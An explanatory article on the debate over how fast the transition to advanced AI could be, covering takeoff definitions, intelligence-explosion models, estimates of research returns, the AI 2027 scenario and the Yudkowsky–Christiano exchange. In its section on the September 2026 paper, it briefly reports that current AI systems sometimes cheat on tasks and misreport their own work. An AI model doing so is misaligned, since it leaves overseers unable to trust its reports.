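# Fast or Gradual: The Debate over the Pace of the Transition to Advanced AI, and the Place of Market-Paced Development

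## What do "fast" and "gradual" mean?

AI researchers, economists, forecasters and policy analysts have long disagreed about the pace of the transition to advanced AI. Much of the disagreement is between people who already expect transformative AI, the usual name for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Some of them think the change could take only months or a few years, while others expect it to take decades. The pace matters because legislatures, courts, schools and employers need time to respond to a new technology, and they would not have enough time if the transition were fast enough.

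Two milestones come up constantly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Researchers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff", but many also use the word for the period when AI's effect on the economy grows explosively, which causes a good deal of confusion.

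For a long time, people argued mainly about when AGI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who builds forecasting models of AI progress, recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a decade ago the question was whether AGI was over a century away or might come within 20 years. Now even people who worry little about catastrophe often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them think AGI is very close but AI's transformation of the physical world is very far off, and that this combination, more than their date for AGI, still divides them from people who worry a lot.

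### Arrival, growth and spread

The debate involves at least three questions: when advanced AI will arrive, how quickly its capabilities will grow after that, and how quickly the economy and institutions will change. A person can expect advanced AI to arrive soon and institutions to change slowly without contradiction.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together:

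- **Capability existence:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** firms and users have built that ability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal transformation onset:** AI starts to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

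Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and daily life after its invention.

Their example is a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right if a laboratory finishes the system in 2030 and hospitals, banks and ministries then spend fifteen years rewriting procedures, settling who is liable for mistakes and retraining staff. In that case AGI would arrive soon, but the change would still be gradual. AGI might also arrive as late as 2050 and then remake the economy by 2053.

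The length of the gap between stages is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. But software can reach users almost at once over the internet, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that future gaps will be as long.

Policymakers in different areas should watch different stages. Safety and security measures have to respond to capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before anyone sells it widely. Labour and education policy can respond to economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

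Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded, so a date for "AGI" means little without a definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Capability growth and diffusion can each be fast or slow, in any combination. Capabilities might improve rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy barely changes. Some observers find this case especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until the companies decided to release something. Alternatively, capabilities might improve modestly while firms adopt each improvement so eagerly that the economy still changes a great deal.

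### Two clocks for a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts.

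At an annual growth rate $g$, output doubles after $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. An economy that grows 3% a year therefore doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, since $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So in a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense, output grows as much in four years as it ordinarily does in a generation. Sarma and colleagues call this extremely rapid by historical standards.

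A slow takeoff could also come on more abruptly than "four-year doubling" suggests. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over the next year, AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, and the total goes from 200% to 400%. Four years before that doubling begins, AI is producing almost nothing. If human output grows 3% a year, total output rises by roughly 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in those four years. Output therefore more than doubles before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. In this toy model, the line between slow and fast falls at about a tripling of AI output per year, and just on the slow side of it,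 growth would go from unusually good to unheard of in about five years.

Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for periods that were fast by Christiano's standard, meaning that the economy doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it most likely did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates for such remote periods are sparse, so neither case is strong evidence. The absence of later cases is more useful, because it means that even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this measure and that a fast one would have no precedent in about five thousand years.

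The two measures can give different results. If capability rises sharply inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the system, the takeoff as Bostrom measures it can be over before world output has changed much. Both endpoints of Bostrom's measure are also vague. Cotra calls them "very slippery", and notes in Planned Obsolescence that the people who predict the very earliest dates for AGI are disproportionately likely to have a milder kind of AGI in mind. Measuring from a weaker system makes the takeoff look longer.

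Cotra prefers to measure the pace by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI that improves AI software produces vastly superhuman systems within months, while physical technology barely speeds up. Those systems then deliver centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to automate the physical side of AI production, such as chips, so the acceleration is more gradual and shows up earlier, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automating research would speed progress up modestly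 or merely keep it going at its previous rate.

Policy writers sometimes use "gradual" to mean something close to that sceptical view. In *The future of AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations describes fast scenarios, in which AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual ones, in which progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems. This usage combines a claim about how quickly AI will advance with a claim about how far it will get, unlike Christiano's slow takeoff, which includes no plateau.

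The most useful distinction for asking whether institutions can cope is how long the transition takes. A fast transition from current AI to transformative AI takes months to a few years, which is too quick for most institutions to respond while it happens. A gradual transition takes many years or decades, and people widely use intermediate systems before the most powerful ones exist. By these definitions, a takeoff that Christiano would call slow can easily be a fast transition.

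### Continuous progress can be very fast

Progress is continuous if it never jumps suddenly above the earlier trend, but continuous progress can still be fast. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it.

Alexander had in mind a forecast by Tom Davidson (2023). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that the more capable AI would need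 about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. He then simulated how long the largest training runs would take to grow by that factor, and got a median of three years. That is an average increase of more than twentyfold a year, with no sudden jump required. His best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, was a further 1 to 12 months.

The three-year forecast refers to what AI could do and does not cover diffusion, which could take much longer. Companies would still have to adapt the systems to particular jobs and supply the machinery the work needs. Even a very clever AI cannot do plumbing, for example, until someone connects it to a robot body. Sarma and colleagues also describe the model's key parameters as highly uncertain and point out that no independent researchers have systematically replicated it. The three-year estimate could therefore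 be badly wrong, but the distinction it illustrates does not depend on the exact number.

The forecast also shows how uninformative the usual labels are. Bostrom would call the step from AGI to superintelligence "moderate". Alexander says that he and others used to call the whole picture a "slow takeoff", a term Davidson considers a misnomer. In one sense the slow version is even faster, because if early AI systems already speed up research a little, and later ones speed it up more, AI is further along at any given date than it would be if little happened until a sudden breakthrough.

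The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word "slow" because newcomers will predictably take it to mean that advanced AI is a long way off. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes arrival date, speed and continuity, and argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. It also says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff" but probably means a continuous one as well.

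### What can set the pace

One possible driver of the transition's speed is a feedback loop inside the laboratories, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. If the loop is strong, the speed depends mainly on how much AI can contribute to research and on the steps it cannot speed up, such as long training runs and building chip factories.

Development is market-paced when expected profit, investment, competition and customer demand set its speed, rather than a public decision. Sarma and colleagues caution that firms may be spending heavily on AI because falling behind a rival who built transformative AI first would be catastrophic for them, rather than because they have good reason to expect it soon. In that case, the pace reflects rivalry at least as much as any considered view of when the technology will be ready.

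In "market-paced" development, the market sets the speed, which can be fast or slow. For example, in CFG's plateau scenario, applications don't deliver the quick economic transformation that investors were promised, so private money for huge new training facilities dries up and progress slows.

People can also choose the pace through company policy, agreements between companies or states, or law. This is deliberate pacing, which covers both a delay to a single release and a binding international limit.

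These influences can act together and are hard to separate in practice. In Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs. Those runs produce AI that does more of the research, which leads to better demonstrations and more investment. A legal limit on the size of training runs would slow both the investment and the AI-driven research.

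| Who uses the definition | What they measure | "Slow" or "gradual" | "Fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries ("moderate" is months or years) | Minutes to days |
| Christiano (2018) | Growth of world output | A four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes without it |
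| Davidson | Time from AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to do 100% | No label; median estimate of three years | No label |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Progress in physical technology once AI automates science | Unrecognisable world within years | Vastly superhuman AI within months, then centuries of technology in months or less |
| CFG | Whether automated research drives capability growth | Plateau and narrower systems | Rapid growth towards autonomous general agents |
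| Sarma and colleagues | Separate dates for capability, deployment and societal transformation | No label | No label |

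## Why might the change be fast?

Building AI is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at intellectual work could take over improving AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition, because each machine has to build a successor that is better at AI research than itself.

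Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing in the 2000s did much to spread the idea of a sudden jump, predicted in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that an AI able to improve its own design would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. He reasoned that if an AI's improvements also make it better at improving itself, the gains should either shrink at each step until progress stalls or grow at each step. Progress slow enough for people to keep up with would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

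Most researchers in this area now discuss a narrower claim, that if AI systems took over the work of a company's AI researchers, the company might make years of progress in months. The claim doesn't depend on a machine that already surpasses everyone or a program that rewrites itself overnight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out this version. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

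People disagree about whether Good's feedback loop has already started. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the AI tools that researchers now use. Some observers see the early stages of the loop, while others consider the tools about as dramatic as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### How the loop works

AI gets better through hardware (more and better chips) and through software, which covers algorithms, training data, code and the way companies organise research. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because its feedback loop is faster. AI systems do research that produces better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more copies of an AI researcher, or a more capable one. A company can put these to work on the next round of research almost immediately, whereas getting better chips usually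 takes years of manufacturing and construction.

AI could do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, a token being a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

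This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models do. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, although the company needs much of that capacity for its customers. And it doesn't account for how useful the ten-millionth researcher would be. But the estimated growth is from thousands of researchers to millions, so the workforce could still grow enormously even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

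The AI research workforce could then keep growing without any new chips. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers in eight months to two years. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer. For comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

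Earlier technologies also had feedback loops. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI could take over a growing share of the work. A better design tool speeds up only part of an engineer's job. If AI did every part of AI research, each improvement would speed up the whole process.

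### A simple model

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for studying innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software and $E$ is the amount of research labour. The number $\lambda$ measures the returns to scale on research labour, meaning how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

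When people do the research, $E$ depends on how many of them the company hires. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting that in gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1-\beta+\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The percentage growth rate of $A$ is then $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises over time if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and falls if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which Chan and colleagues call the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the previous doubling.

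The table shows some cases in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training in roughly that time, according to estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
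| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 years |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.2 years |

The eleventh doubling takes about five weeks with $\beta = 0.8$ and more than two years with $\beta = 1.25$. Progress never stops in the second case, and a thousandfold improvement in nine years would still be a great deal, but the loop would keep slowing down.

In the model, growth is steady only if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are exactly equal, which supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. But when $\lambda$ is only slightly larger than $\beta$, growth speeds up very gradually. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.05, ten doublings take 39 months, compared with 45 months for steady growth. A fairly wide range of values would therefore give growth that looks steady for years.

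Ord raises a different concern, which is that $A$ in such models measures efficiency and not intelligence. Strictly speaking, they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers shoots up while each one stays as clever as before. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, so his values differ from those in the table, but the threshold for acceleration is still 1.)

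### What is the value of r?

The main estimates of $r$ come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. As Chan and colleagues report, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the 90% credible intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a loop that slows down.

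Averaged over the subfields, the central estimates are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. At these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues present this as the outcome after full automation if $r$ stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress.

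The average value of $\lambda$ is surprisingly high. In the standard economic model, $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $r$ stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The difference is modest, but the high value suggests that the estimate may reflect something other than research labour.

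Computing power is the likely source of bias in estimates of $r$. AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Some software improvements also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, gives much larger gains when companies train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the estimates upward, and that $r$ would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed or grew slowly, which is the situation the software loop is meant to describe.

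Other problems could make the estimates understate the pace of change. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, or to the tools around it. A large number of mediocre researchers may also be no substitute for one genius, in which case cleverer AI would add more than a head count suggests. Other errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundaries. The data also measure how cheaply companies can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply they can run one.

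Economists have tested these equations only on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The estimates are a reason to take acceleration seriously, but they can't rule out the feedback loop dying out. Even if $r$ starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

### How suddenly could the loop start?

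The calculations so far start from the point where AI does all the research. In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) look at the period before that. They compare the effect of adding 1% more AI workers with that of adding 1% more human workers. The transition starts when the extra AI workers would speed up progress a tenth as much as the extra humans would, and ends when they would speed it up nine-tenths as much. They call these cut-offs arbitrary and think the transition could last anywhere from months to decades.

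An overnight change is unlikely, partly because each feedback loop has a time lag. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, getting a better chip design into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. AI will also take over different research tasks at different times. Davidson and colleagues expect the most sudden change in software, where the tasks are relatively similar, all take place on a computer, and come with plenty of data. Making chips involves physical work, so AI would probably take it over more slowly.

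They also cite estimates, which they call very speculative, that software research would at first go 2 to 20 times faster once AI had taken over. This jump would come on top of the acceleration in the model above, which starts from today's pace. At 20 times that pace, software efficiency would double in about a week. Since a new model takes three months to train, most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require training from scratch, such as further training of an existing model.

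The AI systems that do AI research might never go on sale. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports that 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best AI systems for coding and research for internal use.

A software loop might also set off slower ones. If it produced much more capable AI, that AI could quickly take over chip design and help shorten the delays in chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, these two effects can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so an explosion is possible even if software alone would not produce one. An explosion that depended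 on chips would probably be slower to start. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* suggests that a pure software explosion would most likely happen first in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, while one driven by chip technology would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Can growth become infinite?

When $r$ is above 1, the doublings in the simple model get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the software becomes infinitely efficient after about 35 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would prevent it. But he thinks the standard equation makes this kind of growth look easier to achieve than it is.

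The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and that they run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

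The computers become infinitely fast after four years, but only because each trip around the loop takes half as long as the one before. Ord calls the length of a trip the "generation time", and his main result is about how it must change.

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain fed back into research at once. Real AI research moves in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th trip around the loop and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that $A$ becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

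$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that infinitely many trips have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly. If the trips take one year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If they shrink only slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, the total time is finite, and even tiny and diminishing improvements are enough. If trips can never take less than some minimum time, a singularity is impossible. With a minimum of three months, only eleven trips would fit into the 35 months in which the simple model reaches infinity.

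Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A loop in which an AI rewrites the instructions and tools it works with might take seconds, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes.

Ord finds a different course more plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth accelerates. Once generation times reach a minimum, progress settles into a much faster exponential, at a speed set by machines. Eventually it levels off as the technology approaches its limits. In this picture, the speed of the transition depends heavily on how short generation times can get, and he suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report them.

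His result doesn't make a fast transition much less likely. If AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration stopped there, a decade of progress would take a year. By most standards that is a fast transition, even without a singularity.

An explosion is hard to recognise in advance. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would suggest that a singularity was coming. But growth rates that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never produce one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion, but can't settle the question without strong assumptions about the curve's future shape.

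### AI 2027, a worked scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the fast view in detail. In its story, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain wants to stay ahead of them and of China, so it trains its systems to be especially good at AI research.

The scenario tracks algorithmic progress with a multiplier. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, which means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. By January 2027, the latest version of a system called Agent-1 can double the pace, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

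The overall speedup is smaller than the multiplier, which applies only to algorithms. Algorithms account for about half of current progress, and the rest comes from additional computing power. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, with the contribution from computing power unchanged, roughly doubles the overall pace.

*AI 2027* also explains why an explosion with a very high multiplier might end within weeks. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year when humans do the research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, AI researchers would hit the same limits after about 18 to 37 days. By then, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 32 to about 1,000.

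The forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 on, it depends mainly on the feedback loop, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors say this part is much less certain. They think events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario, so the changes of 2027 might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They have since moved their forecasts in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median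 was late 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Part of the reason was new data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The two forecasters had thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. That threshold is a personal judgement, so his new date partly reflects how strong the latest model seemed to him.

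These revisions are mostly about when the loop will start. Someone could accept the new dates, still think $r$ is below 1, and so expect automated coders in 2028 but no explosion afterwards.

### What the September 2026 paper claims

Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Extending METR's recent trend, they find that by mid-2028 AI could handle projects that take people several months, although they call this extrapolation tentative. They also acknowledge that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misreport their own work, and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. They are more cautious about what automating this research would lead to.

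They conclude that there is a coherent route to an explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it, but they don't think one has begun. An explosion would require AI to keep accelerating its own progress without additional people or chips. They judge that current productivity gains are still too small for that, though newer systems are probably getting close.

It isn't clear whether experiments need more computing power as AI models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop of AI improving AI. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell that an explosion has started. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, since experiments,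 supply chains and regulation all take time.

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could answer these questions. To estimate $r$ properly, for example, researchers would need to know how the companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures to regulators and independent auditors.

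## Why might the change be gradual?

Someone can accept that AI will help build better AI and still expect a gradual transition. Weaker systems might change the world long before the most powerful ones exist. AI research might depend on steps that AI can't speed up much, and discoveries about the physical world might take time however clever the researcher is. Firms and public bodies might also need decades to adopt what the laboratories produce. These arguments are largely independent of one another.

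### Would weaker systems come first?

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Scott Alexander summarises the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, inventors went from gears to steam engines to railways over many decades, each invention helped with the next, and there was no single moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Alexander considers Hanson's position less relevant now.

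Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that would still be worth an enormous amount of money. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and made huge profits for those six months. If many developers are looking for such opportunities, nobody should be able to leap from an ordinary world straight to superintelligence. Christiano therefore expects world output to double in four years before it doubles in one. Astral Codex Ten gives his probability of a fast takeoff as about one in three.

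Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts that they will have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument, first in Yudkowsky's written comments on the 2018 essay and then in an online conversation. Yudkowsky listed technologies that had crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

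His main example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and humans later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change in design must have made humans vastly more general. AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

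Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or technology. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI developers do want useful systems, so they will look for such improvements from the start. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before setting up a sales department. Sales would then jump overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

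This reply weakens the analogy considerably. Human evolution still shows that a small change can produce a very general intelligence, but it provides little evidence about whether companies seeking useful AI would miss all the valuable intermediate systems. The timing is even harder to infer. Alexander notes that the 7 million years between chimpanzees and humans, out of roughly 500 million years of evolution, would correspond to about one year in the history of AI since 1955, but he considers this comparison very forced.

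Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows if each causes 1.001. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that a tiny improvement might separate the two, so "before" could mean five days rather than five years.

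But the speed of growth above the threshold depends on the generation time, as in Ord's analysis. At a factor of 1.001, a doubling takes 693 generations. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so 693 of them take about a minute or less in a reactor. If each generation were an AI model that took three months to train, 693 generations would take 173 years. AI progress could still explode, but only if the factor rose well above 1 or the generations became very short.

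Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate changes all of society. Gwern, a writer on AI whom Alexander quotes, makes a similar point about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its score on a standard test of text prediction roughly continued the earlier trend, but nobody could have predicted from the trend which abilities would appear at which score. Christiano answers that he is happy to predict gradual growth in things people care about, such as the jobs AI does and how much people pay for them. If Yudkowsky thinks these are the wrong measures, Christiano wants him to propose a better one.

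### What the 2021 conversation settled

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their conversation looking for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve in small steps until they greatly sped up programming. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, might start with less than $10 million in annual revenue and double it every year. Yudkowsky said he couldn't justify being very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano objected that people can't claim events proved them right if they wouldn't say beforehand what they expected.

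Yudkowsky and Christiano later bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds of an early win. Alexander couldn't say exactly how the bet related to the rest of their disagreement, and thought that opinion should shift only a little if Yudkowsky won it. The two theories are hard to test against each other because Yudkowsky's allows for steady progress until shortly before a catastrophe. Years of steady progress would therefore fit both, although they would fit Christiano's better because he predicted them.

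One important crux in the conversation was how much money and competition there will be. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's wide margin over earlier Go programs to a large laboratory, the AI company DeepMind, entering a field of individual programmers. He expected such leaps to become rare once companies had spent trillions of dollars on AI and found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that so much money would arrive, because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning enough to attract it. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The argument from weaker systems is therefore strongest when the field is crowded and investment grows steadily.

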